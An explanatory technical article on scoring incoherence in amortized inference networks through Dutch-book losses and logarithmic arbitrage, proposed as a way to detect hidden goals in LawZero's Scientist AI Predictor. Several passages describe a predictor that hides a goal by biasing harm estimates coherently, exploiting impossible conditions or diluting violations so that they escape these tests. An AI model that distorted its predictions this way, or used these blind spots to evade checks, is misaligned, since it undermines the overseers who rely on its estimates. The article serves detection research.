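# Measuring Incoherence in Amortized Inference Networks and Setting Tolerance Thresholds

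## What an incoherence test measures in a trained inference network

An amortized inference network is a neural network that takes a question about uncertain events and returns an approximate probability in one pass, without calculating it afresh from an underlying model. Answers calculated exactly from a single probability model always obey the laws of probability, but a trained network's answers may not. For example, it may return 0.30 for "it will rain tomorrow" and 0.71 for "it will not rain tomorrow", although the two should sum to 1. An incoherence test gives the network groups of related questions and measures how far its answers depart from those laws. The test requires no answer key, which makes it attractive for questions where nobody has one, such as whether an action will cause harm next year.

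### From exact posteriors to a trained network

A posterior is the probability that a model assigns to a statement after conditioning on evidence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, uses wet grass to show why posteriors are hard to compute. It is easy to write down the probability that the grass is wet if it is raining, but much harder to calculate the probability that it is raining if the grass is wet, because that requires summing over every other way the grass could have become wet (snow, sleet, a sprinkler) and every combination of these with any other unstated variables. Thirty unstated yes-or-no variables give about a billion combinations.

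Amortization moves this work into training. Suppose a weather model simulates 1,000 days. The grass is wet on 410 of them, and it rains on 270 of those 410. Engineers show the network the wet-grass days one at a time and penalize it by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome, rain or no rain. The output that minimizes the average penalty over those days is 270/410, or about 0.66, which is the posterior probability of rain given wet grass. The network learns this value without performing the sum. Engineers repeat this for many kinds of query, and the network learns to answer queries that were not in its training. The 2025 paper favours generative flow networks, a family of methods whose training loss is zero only when the network outputs the exact posterior.

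No real network achieves this. Training also rewards low average error across queries, and penalizing each query separately does not require the answers to be consistent with one another.

### The laws, with one example

Let R stand for rain and W for wet grass, and suppose the exact model gives P(R) = 0.30, P(W given R) = 0.90 and P(W given not R) = 0.20. These three numbers determine every other probability about R and W. Rain and wet grass together have probability 0.27, wet grass without rain 0.14, and wet grass overall 0.41.

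Suppose a network returns the right values for most of these questions but 0.71 for "not R" and 0.24 for "R and W". The questions form a linked query set, meaning that laws of logic or probability constrain their answers. For each law, the tester compares the queried value, which is the network's direct answer, with the implied value, which follows from its other answers. The residual is the queried value minus the implied value.

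| Law | Requirement | Implied | Queried | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complement | P(not R) = 1 − P(R) | 0.70 | 0.71 | +0.01 |
| Product rule | P(R and W) = P(R) × P(W given R) | 0.27 | 0.24 | −0.03 |
| Additivity | P(W) = P(R and W) + P(not R and W) | 0.38 | 0.41 | +0.03 |
| Total probability | P(W) = P(R) × P(W given R) + [1 − P(R)] × P(W given not R) | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0 |
| Inclusion | P(R and W) ≤ P(R) | at most 0.30 | 0.24 | none |

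A single residual does not identify which answer is at fault. The product rule fails by 0.03, but the error could be in any of the three answers it uses. Laws that share answers help narrow this down. The product rule and additivity both involve "R and W" and both fail, while total probability does not involve it and holds. The simplest explanation is that the answer for "R and W", 0.24, is at fault. Because the laws overlap, one queried value can also have several implied values (0.38 and 0.41 for wet grass here), so a tester has to say how the implied value in a comparison was derived.

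The proportional difference is often more useful. The log-ratio residual measures it as the natural logarithm of the ratio of the queried value to the implied value, here ln(0.24/0.27), or about −0.12.

Inclusion is the weakest law in the table. It would still hold if the network had returned 0.05 or zero for "R and W".

### The coherent set

An answer vector is in the coherent set if some single probability distribution could produce it. The shape of this set explains why checking some laws reveals small errors and checking others does not. The answers for R and "not R" give a point in a unit square. The coherent set is the diagonal line on which the two answers sum to 1, and almost any error moves the point off the line.

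The possible answers to R, "W given R" and "R and W" form a unit cube, and the coherent ones lie on a curved surface where the third answer equals the product of the first two. A surface has no volume, so an arbitrary error in one answer is nearly always detectable. If W replaces "W given R", the coherent answers instead fill a solid tetrahedron, which has the four possible states of the world as its corners and takes up one-sixth of the cube. The network's answers of 0.30, 0.41 and 0.24 lie well inside it, so a tester who asked only those three questions would find nothing wrong until they added "W given R".

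The same geometry shows how the error could go undetected. If the network still returned 0.24 for "R and W", it would have to return 0.80 instead of 0.90 for "W given R", and 0.38 instead of 0.41 for W, for every law involving the joint answer to hold. If the tester also asked for the probability of rain given wet grass, that answer would have to move from 0.66 to 0.63. A joint distribution over two statements has only three free numbers, so each further question about them adds a constraint that the distorted answers must satisfy.

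### Why anyone would test a predictor this way

LawZero, a nonprofit that Bengio founded, is developing a system called the Scientist AI. Its core, the Predictor, takes a statement in natural language and returns the probability that the statement is true. Its designers want it to have no goals, so that its probabilities don't shift because of what people will do after reading them. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* acknowledges the concern that a Predictor may be accurate and still have hidden goals. In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) described such hidden agency as biased predictions that lead people to give the system more power or computing resources.

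*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* discusses how this could arise in the inference network. One way is through questions that condition on an impossible event. The answer to such a question is zero divided by zero, so any output satisfies the training objective, and a hidden process could pick whichever output suits it. A product-rule test can't detect this either, because on the surface in the cube, "W given R" can take any value when P(R) is zero. The paper proposes keeping inconsistent questions out. It also gives a reason to expect hidden agency to leave traces. The network's capacity is limited, so an extra task such as planning a takeover would make its predictions less precise somewhere else.

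The reasoning behind an incoherence test appears most clearly in the technical paper behind LawZero's proposal, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026). *Safety from Honesty* describes a second component, the Explainer, which proposes intermediate statements. The Predictor assigns each one a probability, and those probabilities feed into the final answer. A rationale that looks plausible but does not support its conclusion must then violate the consistency constraints among the probabilities, and the training objective penalizes it. The paper relies on this penalty during training. The same reasoning can be extended to a finished network, because a goal that shifts a few answers may leave related answers unchanged, and a tester can measure the mismatch. The paper does suggest contradiction and entailment tests for a concrete system,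 but their purpose is to check that the system reads statements with their intended meaning.

That step may not hold. Bengio and colleagues say the remaining concern is an optimizing process inside the network's weights that gives generally coherent explanations while steering the safety-critical outputs. They argue that a dangerous Predictor would have to make many false judgments of safety that are consistent with one another, and they think such coordination is rare. In their example, a mental-health chatbot's safety filter must fail on 100 turns for each of 100 users. If one Predictor in a hundred makes any given error, and the errors are independent, the fraction that makes all of them is 10 to the power −20,000. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues similarly argue in *The Scientist AI* that a randomly initialized network is unlikely to arrive by chance at the many coordinated choices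 that a persistent goal requires.

That number depends almost entirely on the assumption that errors are independent. The authors partly concede this, calling independence a heuristic and saying their theorem does not assume it. A single internal feature that lowered every estimate of harm would produce all 10,000 errors at once. But a tester may still be able to detect such a distortion, because a safety filter relies on a narrow kind of question, roughly how likely harm is if the system releases a given answer. The distortion could be perfectly consistent across those questions and still conflict with the network's answers to others, such as how likely each route to the harm is and how likely the harm is given each route.

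### Where violations come from

Most violations will come from approximation error rather than from goals. This error is the gap between the network's answer and the exact answer of the model it learned to approximate. Bengio and colleagues state that in practice their Predictor will never exactly represent a consistent probability distribution. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* describes two ways that finite training produces the error. The network can miss a good explanation of the data, or it can find the explanation but get its details slightly wrong, which leaves small inconsistencies between the pieces. The paper calls the resulting uncertainty "computational" because more computation would reduce it without new data. It also likens a network's immediate answers to human intuition, which is fast and not always very coherent.

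Sampling noise is variation between repeated answers to the same query. A single deterministic pass has none, because it returns the same number every time. But the Predictor can also average over sets of intermediate statements that the Explainer samples, and then two identical queries can get different answers. Repeating the query measures this noise, and averaging more samples reduces it. If individual samples have a standard deviation of 0.10, the mean of 100 independent samples has a standard deviation of 0.01.

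Averaging can turn coherent answers into incoherent ones, because the product-rule surface is curved. Suppose half the runs return 0.20, 0.80 and 0.16 for R, "W given R" and "R and W", and the other half return 0.40, 1.00 and 0.40. Every run satisfies the product rule exactly, but the averages are 0.30, 0.90 and 0.28, and 0.30 × 0.90 is 0.27. The residual of 0.01 is the covariance between the first two answers across runs, so averaging more runs does not remove it.

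A targeted distortion is a systematic shift confined to a small class of answers, whatever its cause. A hidden goal could produce one, as could biased training data on a single topic or a habit of telling users what they want to hear. Like approximation error, it persists when the test is repeated, so a tester can separate the two only by their pattern. Errors that scatter across topics and in both directions look like ordinary approximation, while errors that all lower the probability of one kind of harm look targeted. This pattern is not conclusive, because a network that missed one important explanation in training would also be wrong in the same direction on every question that depends on it. A concentrated, one-sided shift is therefore worth investigating, but it does not by itself show that the network has a hidden goal.

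### Coherent and wrong

A network can pass every incoherence test and still be badly wrong. If it returned 0.90 for rain, 0.10 for wet grass given rain, and 0.09 for both, the product rule would hold exactly, though all three answers are far from the exact model's. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) applies such tests to language models and requires a violation metric to equal zero exactly when the forecasts satisfy the relation that the questions impose. Many incorrect forecasts therefore score zero, as correct ones do.

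Incoherence does, however, imply error. In the rain example, the product-rule residual of −0.03 means that at least one of the three answers is off by nearly 0.014, because no coherent triple is closer to the network's answers than that. Incoherence therefore gives a lower bound on the network's error, but no upper bound.

An incoherence test cannot detect whether a network has committed to one of several world models that all fit the data, because the answers from any single world model are coherent. A reader commenting on a summary of *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* turned this limit into an objection to the Scientist AI, arguing that a sufficiently capable system might choose among such models, each offering "entirely consistent answers" to every question, and nobody could tell. The paper has a partial reply. The correct posterior averages over all the plausible theories,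 so committing to one would be an error under the training objective. But that describes the optimum, which a finitely trained network does not reach. Detecting the choice would require comparing the network's answers with exact posteriors, which can be computed only for small models.

### What the tester has to choose

A tester can score a linked query set by its plain residual or by its Dutch-book loss, which is the largest loss per unit of permitted stake that a bettor could force on someone trading at the network's probabilities. Logarithmic scores give more weight to proportional errors, so they rank the same violations differently.

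A serious test runs many sets, so the tester must also decide how to combine their scores. If 999 sets have a residual of 0.01 and one has a residual of 0.20, the bad set raises the mean only from 0.01 to 0.0102, while the maximum is 0.20. The tester then sets a tolerance threshold, the score above which they no longer attribute a violation to approximation error and sampling noise. Every trained network will fail if the threshold is too low, but a distortion large enough to matter will pass as ordinary error if it is too high.

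## Scoring one set of answers by the loss a bettor can force

A residual measures how far the network's answers break a single law. A linked query set usually involves many laws, so the tester needs one score that covers them all. One way to get it is to treat the answers as prices. A hypothetical bookmaker posts the network's probabilities and accepts any bet at those prices, for or against. If a bettor can choose a combination of bets that makes money whatever happens, the answers are incoherent, and the size of the guaranteed profit indicates how incoherent. Statisticians and philosophers call such a combination a Dutch book.

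### De Finetti's theorem

In 1937 Bruno de Finetti proved that, for any finite collection of events, a bettor can make a Dutch book if and only if no single probability distribution could produce all the prices. So the Dutch-book loss is zero exactly when the answers lie in the coherent set.

If the prices come from one distribution, every bet, and therefore every combination of bets, has an expected profit of zero under that distribution, so no combination can make money in every outcome. The converse, that every incoherent set of prices allows a Dutch book, is harder to prove. It matters for testing because answers that pass cannot fail any other coherence test applied to the same answers, as Andrews (2026) points out in *Revealed Rationality*. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* checks only selected relations, so it can miss violations of others.

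### The linear program

Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, turn the theorem into a calculation. In their example, a language model answered questions about a stock's return on the next trading day, measured in standard deviations of its recent returns. It gave a probability of 0.4000 that the return would fall between −1 and 0, 0.3833 between 0 and 1, and 0.8167 between −1 and 1. The first two should sum to the third, but they sum to 0.7833, which is 0.0334 less than the third.

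The tester lists the possible outcomes, as finely as the events can distinguish them, and builds a matrix M with a row for each event and a column for each outcome. An entry is 1 if the event occurs in that outcome and 0 if it doesn't.

| Event | Return from −1 to 0 | Return from 0 to 1 | Any other return | Price | Best stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| From −1 to 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.4000 | +1/3 |
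| From 0 to 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.3833 | +1/3 |
| From −1 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.8167 | −1/3 |

A bet with stake b on an event with price p costs b × p and pays b if the event occurs. The bettor's net payoff from event i in outcome j is therefore bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), and a negative stake is a bet against the event. The linear program looks for the stakes with the best worst case:

maximize t, subject to Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ≥ t for every outcome j, and Σᵢ |bᵢ| ≤ 1.

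The bettor buys a third of a unit of each narrow range and sells a third of a unit of the wide one. The purchases cost 0.7833/3 and the sale brings in 0.8167/3, so the bettor starts 0.0111 ahead. If the return lands in either narrow range, the bettor collects a third of a unit on that range and owes a third on the wide one. If it lands anywhere else, nobody owes anything. The payoffs cancel in both cases, so the Dutch-book loss is 0.0111.

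The model had answered 14 questions about this return, and the best stakes on the other eleven were zero. So the solution also helps locate a violation, because the answers with nonzero stakes form a group that conflicts.

The program can become very large, because each unrelated yes-or-no statement doubles the number of columns. *Notes on measuring inconsistency in probabilistic logic* (De Bona and Finger, 2014) describes column generation, which adds columns only as the solution needs them and has handled thousands of probabilities. But no known method is fast in every case. *Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) considers a test that takes less computation because the bettor may combine only a few questions at a time, but it can miss violations that involve larger groups. Suppose three thermometers each read either high or low, and a network gives probability 0.9 that each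 pair disagrees. Any two of these answers are compatible, but the three pairs can't all disagree at once, so coherent probabilities would sum to at most 2. These sum to 2.7. A bettor limited to two questions at a time can't guarantee a profit, while one who combines all three is guaranteed 0.23 per unit of total stake.

### Why the stakes need a cap

If a set of bets wins one cent in every outcome, a set a thousand times larger wins ten dollars. Without a cap on the size of the bets, any violation gives the bettor unlimited profit, so a rounding error gets the same score as a serious contradiction. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (2002), in *Measures of incoherence*, observe that the size of the bets reflects how much the bettor wants to wager, not how incoherent the prices are. The tester therefore has to divide the profit by a measure of the bets' size, and the score depends on which measure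 the tester chooses.

The program above caps the sum of all the stakes at 1. An alternative is to cap each stake at 1 separately. Under either cap, the largest loss the bettor can force equals a distance from the answers to the coherent set.

The bettor wants to maximize the worst-case payoff. Letting the opponent choose a probability distribution π over outcomes instead of a single outcome doesn't change that payoff, because an average is never lower than the worst case. The vector Mπ contains the coherent answers under π, and the bettor's expected payoff is b · (Mπ − p). This is linear in b and in π, and both range over closed, bounded, convex sets. By the minimax theorem, the optimal expected payoff is therefore the same whichever player moves first. If the opponent chooses π first, the bettor faces a known list of gaps between the coherent answers Mπ and the network's answers p.

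If the cap applies to the total stake, the bettor does best by putting everything on the largest gap. The opponent picks π to make that largest gap as small as possible. The Dutch-book loss is therefore the smallest d such that the answers can be made coherent by moving each one by at most d. If each stake has its own cap, the bettor puts a full unit on every gap, in whichever direction is profitable, and earns the sum of the gaps. The loss is then the smallest total movement that makes the answers coherent. De Bona and Finger prove both results. Since both distances are positive for any incoherent answers, the derivation also proves the harder half of de Finetti's theorem, that a bettor can always force a loss on incoherent answers.

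In the stock example, raising the two narrow ranges to 0.4111 and 0.3944 and lowering the wide one to 0.8056 makes the answers coherent, and no answer moves by more than 0.0111. The total movement is 0.0334, which is also the profit on a full unit of each bet.

Like the earlier distance to the product-rule surface, both distances are lower bounds on the network's error. A total-stake score of 0.0111 means that at least one answer is wrong by 0.0111 or more. A separate-stake score of 0.0334 means that the absolute errors sum to at least 0.0334.

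But it would be a mistake to treat the nearest coherent vector as a corrected set of answers. Konek's *Degrees of Incoherence, Dutch Bookability & Guidance Value* gives the example of a man who knows that a coin lands heads 20% of the time but assigns 0.2 to heads and 0.2 to tails. His loss per unit of total stake is 0.3, and the nearest coherent pair is 0.5 and 0.5. Moving toward that pair steadily reduces the loss, but it also moves his answer for heads away from the correct value. Suppose he has to choose between a gamble that pays 3 on heads and 4 on tails and one that loses 1 on heads and pays 6 on tails. The second is better on average, by 4.6 to 3.8, but he picks the first once his probability for heads passes one-third.

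### Conditional questions

Many of the questions an inference network answers are conditional, and a bet on a conditional question stands only if the condition holds. For example, if it doesn't rain, the bookmaker cancels any bet on "wet grass given rain", and nobody wins or loses.

The network described earlier gave probabilities of 0.30 for rain, 0.90 for wet grass given rain, and 0.24 for both. A bettor can buy one unit of "rain and wet grass" and sell one unit of "wet grass given rain" and 0.9 units of "rain". The bettor then makes 0.03 whether or not it rains and whether or not the grass is wet. The score is this profit divided by the sum of the stakes, 0.03 / 2.9, or about 0.0103.

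The nearest coherent triple is nearly 0.014 away, as shown in the previous section. The Dutch-book loss is lower because it weights an error in a conditional answer by the probability of the condition. De Bona and Finger, who adapt this weighting from the computer scientist Nico Potyka, give a practical reason for it. Adjusting the conditional probabilities directly creates a problem with several local optima, where a solver can get stuck, while the weighted version is a linear program.

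Because of the weighting, errors in probabilities conditional on a rare event barely affect the score. Suppose a network gives 0.001 for a severe storm, 0.90 for a flood given the storm, and 0.0005 for both. The first and last answers imply a probability of 0.50 for a flood given the storm, 40 percentage points below the network's direct answer. The same three kinds of bet earn 0.0004 on stakes of 2.9, for a score of 0.00014. Rounding every answer to three decimal places could produce a higher score.

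### How long identities dilute a violation

A total-stake cap has a related weakness even when every question is unconditional. If an identity involves n answers and fails by g, the bettor must spread the stake across all n to remove the risk, so the guaranteed profit is g/n.

Suppose a harm can come about by exactly one of nine routes. The network's probabilities for the routes sum to 0.15, but it gives the harm itself a probability of only 0.05. A safety filter would use the 0.05, which is a third of what the route probabilities imply. The gap is 0.10 and the identity has ten terms, so the score is 0.10 divided by 10, or 0.01. A network that returned 0.51 for "rain" and 0.51 for "no rain" would get the same score.

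Dividing by ten is harmless if the tester only compares identities of the same length, because their ranking stays the same. It matters when one threshold covers both short and long identities. The tester can cap each stake separately, which restores the score to 0.10, or ask another question. Suppose the network also answers "will the harm occur by at least one of these nine routes?" with 0.15. That answer and the 0.05 are two prices for the same event, so the identity between them has two terms and the total-stake score rises to 0.05. Adding questions to a set never lowers this score, and well-chosen intermediate questions can raise it considerably.

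### Escrow

Schervish and colleagues also consider sizing a bet by the most the bookmaker could lose on it or by the most the bettor could lose. They call these amounts escrows, because they are what each party would have to deposit to guarantee payment. A bookmaker who buys a one-unit bet at a price of 0.05 can lose only 0.05, but one who sells it at that price can lose 0.95.

Their example is a bookmaker who will pay 0.60 for a bet on an event and 0.60 for a bet on its complement. If the bookmaker buys one unit of each, he pays 1.20 and gets back 1, a certain loss of 0.20. The table shows the effect of each cap on this example and on the harm with nine routes.

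| What the tester caps at 1 | Event and complement both at 0.60 | Harm at 0.05, routes totalling 0.15 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of all stakes | 0.10 | 0.010 |
| Each stake separately | 0.20 | 0.100 |
| Sum of the bookmaker's escrows | 0.17 | 0.091 |
| Sum of the bettor's escrows | 0.25 | 0.011 |

The bookmaker's escrow does well on the harm example. The bookmaker buys nine bets on the routes, which together put only 0.15 at risk, so the length of the identity hardly matters. The method loses this advantage if the network overstates the harm. If the network gave 0.15 for the harm and a total of 0.05 for the routes, the bookmaker would sell the nine bets and have 8.95 at risk on them, and the score would fall to 0.011. This asymmetry may be acceptable to a tester who worries mainly about understated harm.

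The score based on the bettor's escrow depends on how the excess is spread across the prices. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane (1999), in *How Sets of Coherent Probabilities May Serve as Models*, compare two bookmakers who each set prices summing to 1.5 on three exclusive events, one of which must happen. Prices of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 give a score of one-third. Prices of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.2 give three-sevenths, because the bettor does better by leaving out the third event. The total-stake score is 0.17 for both.

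Both escrow measures can jump to extreme values when probabilities are at or near 0 or 1. If the network gives a contradiction a probability of 0.001, the bookmaker is certain to lose 0.001 on that bet, which is also the most it can lose, so the bookmaker's-escrow score is 1, the maximum. If the network gives exactly zero, the score is zero. Many networks can't output an exact zero, so they would get the maximum score on every contradiction. De Bona and Finger note that the bettor's-escrow score is infinite if the network gives probability 1 to both a statement and its negation, because the bettor then risks nothing. The two stake caps avoid these jumps.

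### Separate violations in one set

The total-stake cap also makes the score reflect only the worst violation. If one pair of complements is priced at 0.60 each, the score is 0.10. If a second, unrelated pair has the same prices, the score is still 0.10, because the bettor earns no more by splitting the stake between two equally good Dutch books than by using one.

Julia Staffel objected that the normalizations of Schervish and colleagues give unreasonable results in cases like these, and proposed limiting the stake on each bet. She originally allowed only stakes of −1, 0 or 1. De Bona and Finger proved that no Dutch book can then be made against some incoherent sets, and fixed the problem by allowing any stake between −1 and 1. De Bona and Staffel adopt a measure of this kind in *Updating Incoherent Credences* (2021). It adds up unrelated violations, so the two faulty pairs together score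 0.40, while one alone scores 0.20.

Adding up the losses is clearly right for Staffel's purpose, which is to measure how incoherent a person's opinions are overall, but it can be wrong for finding a targeted distortion. Suppose 50 unrelated pairs of complements are each off by 0.01 from ordinary approximation error. With a cap on each stake, the losses add up to a score of 0.50. If one pair is instead off by 0.10, the score rises to 0.59, which is easy to overlook. With a cap on the total stake, the same change raises the score from 0.005 to 0.05.

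The choice depends on how many identities the set contains and how long they are. A total-stake cap suits a large set of short identities, because it picks out the worst violation. A separate cap on each stake suits a single long identity. The bookmaker's escrow is worth adding when the tester suspects that the network understates a whole relative to many improbable parts. A set that contains both long identities and many short ones probably needs both stake caps, and the second takes little computation.

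None of the four scores gives much weight to proportional error at low probabilities. If the probabilities of the nine routes sum to 0.010 and the network gives the harm a probability of 0.001, it has understated that probability tenfold, yet no score in the table would exceed 0.009. Logarithmic arbitrage, which comes next, is more sensitive to ratios.

### What the test found in language models

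Andrews and Sarkar ran the largest study described so far that uses the total-stake program. They drew 100 stock-days (one stock on one date) from August to December 2025 and gave each model the previous 60 daily returns. They divided the next day's return into four ranges, which combine into 14 events, excluding the impossible and certain events. The models answered each question in a separate session, with no access to their other answers. The study collected 365,100 answers across 15 models and all variations.

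The most coherent model was GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, with an average loss of 0.0021. The models' rounding to four decimal places can account for at most 0.00005 of that. The loss was at least 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and at least 0.01 on six. The least coherent model, Mistral Small 3.2, averaged 0.199, nearly a hundred times as much. By the distance result, the tester would typically have to move at least one of Mistral's answers by about 20 percentage points to make them coherent.

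Accuracy varied far less. Andrews and Sarkar measured it by the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not). Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216. The models' rankings by Brier score and by Dutch-book loss still agreed closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91, where 1 would mean identical order. Of 105 pairs of models, 101 differed clearly in their Dutch-book loss, but only 32 differed clearly in their Brier score.

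Most of the remaining experiments used GPT-OSS-120B alone. Questions that linked two stocks or several days raised the loss. Adding questions can never lower a total-stake score, so the extra questions alone could have caused the increase. Andrews and Sarkar therefore ran a second comparison that kept the number of questions the same and changed only how tightly they were logically linked. The more tightly linked sets still scored higher, by 0.0010 for two stocks and 0.0021 for two days. A tester who asks only loosely related questions will therefore understate the model's incoherence.

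The wording of the query also affected the loss. Including a count of how many past returns fell in each range lowered the loss, while telling the model to do the counting itself and then apply judgment raised it sharply. Adding a company headline also raised it, as did most of the irrelevant notes that Andrews and Sarkar inserted, including one about having had coffee and one about a phone battery at 70%. Two of the worst were a remark that the asker's "gut says the probability is around 70%" and an expression of optimism. In some cases an irrelevant detail raised the loss tenfold.

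Asking for all 14 probabilities in a single query reduced the loss almost to the level of rounding error. Repeating a query and averaging the answers helped only a little, because 95% of answers were identical across five attempts. Averaging could create incoherence under the product rule, but it cannot here because all the questions were unconditional and the coherent set has no curved surface. Most of the model's incoherence was therefore systematic rather than sampling noise.

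The study covers only stock returns. Andrews and Sarkar chose GPT-OSS-120B for the detailed experiments partly because early trials suggested it was unusually coherent. They don't claim that the models' ranking would hold under other prompts.

### What carries over to inference networks

The linear program applies unchanged to an amortized inference network, since it needs only the answers and the logical relations between them. The stock study's scores probably don't transfer, because it tested general language models that learned from text, while an amortized inference network trains directly on posteriors. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (Filbry, Melo and Gal, 2026) cites several earlier studies in which transformers approximated Bayesian inference after being trained to do so. Such networks would probably score lower than the models in the stock study, but that study did not test any.

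The separate-session results are the closest analogy to a network that answers each query in its own pass. Filbry and colleagues distinguish between asking related questions in separate chats, which tests whether a single distribution fits all of a model's answers, and asking them in one chat, which tests only whether the model stays consistent within a conversation. Since the network has no earlier conversation as context, the near-perfect score from the 14-question prompt doesn't indicate how it would score.

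A useful test is to add a condition that the exact model treats as irrelevant, such as the result of an unrelated coin toss, and check whether the answer changes. The two answers should be equal, so the identity has only two terms and there is little dilution. Dragonevskiy ran a similar test on small language models by asking about the same claim in different formats. Answers within one format were close to coherent, but bets across formats or between a claim and its negation earned up to 0.15 per unit of stake.

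Dragonevskiy also trained models against a bettor, which cut the loss on negations by two orders of magnitude. Half of the first runs collapsed into uninformative answers, and adding a penalty for poor calibration prevented this. The largest model, with 7 billion parameters, still combined near-zero loss with near-total confidence on most questions. This is a single-author preprint with small models, but the result is expected from the theorem, because a network that assigns every statement a probability of 0 or 1 in a logically consistent way has no Dutch-book loss. Training against the score can therefore lower it without making the network more accurate.

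The correlation of 0.91 with accuracy is weak evidence about a distortion confined to a few answers. It comes from comparing whole models on ordinary questions, where general competence plausibly improves both measures.

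## Scoring one set of answers with the logarithmic rule

The Dutch-book loss needs a cap on stakes because the bookmaker accepts bets of any size at a fixed price. The cap is unnecessary if a market maker raises the price of a bet as a trader buys it. Daniel Paleka and colleagues use such a market maker in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. The forecaster's answers are the opening prices, and the score, called logarithmic arbitrage, is the largest profit a trader can guarantee by moving those prices.

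### How the market maker pays

The design comes from the economist Robin Hanson. A trader who moves the price of a statement from f to p receives ln(p/f) if the statement turns out true and ln((1 − p)/(1 − f)) if it turns out false. Moving "rain" from 0.50 to 0.60 earns 0.18 if it rains and loses 0.22 if it doesn't. Each further rise in price adds less to the possible gain and more to the possible loss, so the best trade has a finite size.

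Now suppose the network gives x for "rain" and y for "no rain". The trader should finish at coherent prices, p and 1 − p, because any guaranteed profit left in the final prices is profit the trader has missed. The total payoff on the two questions is:

- 2 ln p − ln[x(1 − y)] if it rains
- 2 ln(1 − p) − ln[(1 − x)y] if it doesn't

Raising p increases the first payoff and decreases the second, so the worst case is best where they are equal. Solving for p gives

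p = √(x(1 − y)) / [√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)]

and substituting this into either payoff gives the score:

V = −2 ln[√(x(1 − y)) + √((1 − x)y)]

The sum in brackets equals 1 when x and y sum to 1, and is smaller otherwise.

| Answers for a statement and its negation | Distance of their sum from 1 | Trader's final prices | Dutch-book loss, total stake capped | Logarithmic arbitrage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
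| 0.50 and 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.495 and 0.505 | 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| 0.50 and 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.450 and 0.550 | 0.050 | 0.010 |
| 0.89 and 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.966 and 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.057 |

The sums of the last two pairs are equally far from one, but the logarithmic scores differ by a factor of nearly six. An answer of 0.89 implies 0.11 for the negation, which is eleven times the 0.01 that the network gave. An answer of 0.50 implies 0.50 for the negation, and the network gave 0.60, which is only 1.2 times as large.

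In the first two rows, a gap ten times as large scores about a hundred times as much. For small gaps, the score is roughly the square of the gap divided by 4m(1 − m), where m is the probability the answers are close to. Squaring helps a single large error stand out from many small ones. In the earlier example of 50 unrelated pairs, each off by 0.01, increasing one pair's error to 0.10 raised the separate-stake score from 0.50 to only 0.59. The same change triples total logarithmic arbitrage, from 0.005 to 0.015, if all the answers are near 0.5.

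The formula also covers other laws. If the queried value is v and the implied value is u, it becomes

V = −2 ln[√(uv) + √((1 − u)(1 − v))]

For two wordings of one question, u and v are the two answers. Paleka and colleagues' formula for the product rule also has this form if u and v refer to the joint statement. The rain network gave 0.24 for "rain and wet grass", and its other answers implied 0.27, so its score is 0.0012. Paleka and colleagues doubt that every law can fit this pattern, because the product-rule score depends on more than the queried and implied values of the first statement. For most of the other laws, they had to find the trader's best prices numerically.

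### The same score as a divergence

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far one probability is from another. For a yes-or-no question, the divergence from q to f is

D(q‖f) = q ln(q/f) + (1 − q) ln[(1 − q)/(1 − f)]

D(q‖f) is the average extra logarithmic penalty for stating f when the true probability is q. It is zero only if the two are equal. The order of the arguments matters, since D(0.11‖0.01) is 0.17 while D(0.01‖0.11) is 0.08.

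For unconditional questions, logarithmic arbitrage equals the smallest total divergence from any coherent answers to the network's answers. The proof has two halves.

Suppose outcomes follow some probability distribution, and let q be the coherent answers it produces. A trader who moves the prices from f to p earns, on average, the total of D(q‖f) minus the total of D(q‖p). The second total can't be negative, so the average profit is at most the total of D(q‖f), and the guaranteed profit can't exceed the average. This bound holds for every coherent q, including the nearest one, q*, so the score can't exceed the smallest total divergence.

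The trader can also earn that much, by moving the prices to q*. This follows from an inequality that Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, use in their main proof. With D now summed over the questions, every coherent vector z satisfies

D(z‖f) − D(z‖q*) ≥ D(q*‖f)

Each possible outcome is a coherent vector of ones and zeros. When z is an outcome, the left side equals what the trader earns in it, so the trader earns at least D(q*‖f) whatever happens.

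So the trader's final prices in the table are also the nearest coherent answers. In the last row, the divergence is 0.039 from 0.966 to 0.89 and 0.018 from 0.034 to 0.01, which add up to the score of 0.057.

The total divergence is a convex function of the probabilities of the outcomes, so a standard solver can minimize it without getting stuck in a local optimum. The tester should keep answers slightly away from 0 and 1, because a network that returned zero for both "rain" and "no rain" would have an infinite score.

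For a conditional question, the market maker cancels the trade if the condition fails, so we multiply the divergence for that answer by the probability of the condition. Like the Dutch-book loss, logarithmic arbitrage therefore gives low scores to incoherent answers about rare conditions. The earlier answers about a storm and a flood, for example, score only 0.00006.

### Long identities and small probabilities

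The logarithmic rule handles the harm with nine routes much better than a cap on the total stake does. The network put the harm at 0.05 and the routes at 0.15 in total. The cap gave this violation the same score as answers of 0.51 for both "rain" and "no rain", whereas logarithmic arbitrage is 0.028 for the harm and 0.0004 for the rain. The logarithmic score also hardly depends on the direction of the error. If the network put the harm at 0.15 and the routes at 0.05 in total, the score would be 0.029, whereas the same reversal reduced the bookmaker's-escrow score from 0.091 to 0.011.

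When all the probabilities are small, the score is approximately (√s − √h)², where s is the sum of the answers for the routes and h is the answer for the harm. The formula doesn't depend on the number of routes, so the score for a given violation no longer shrinks as the identity gets longer.

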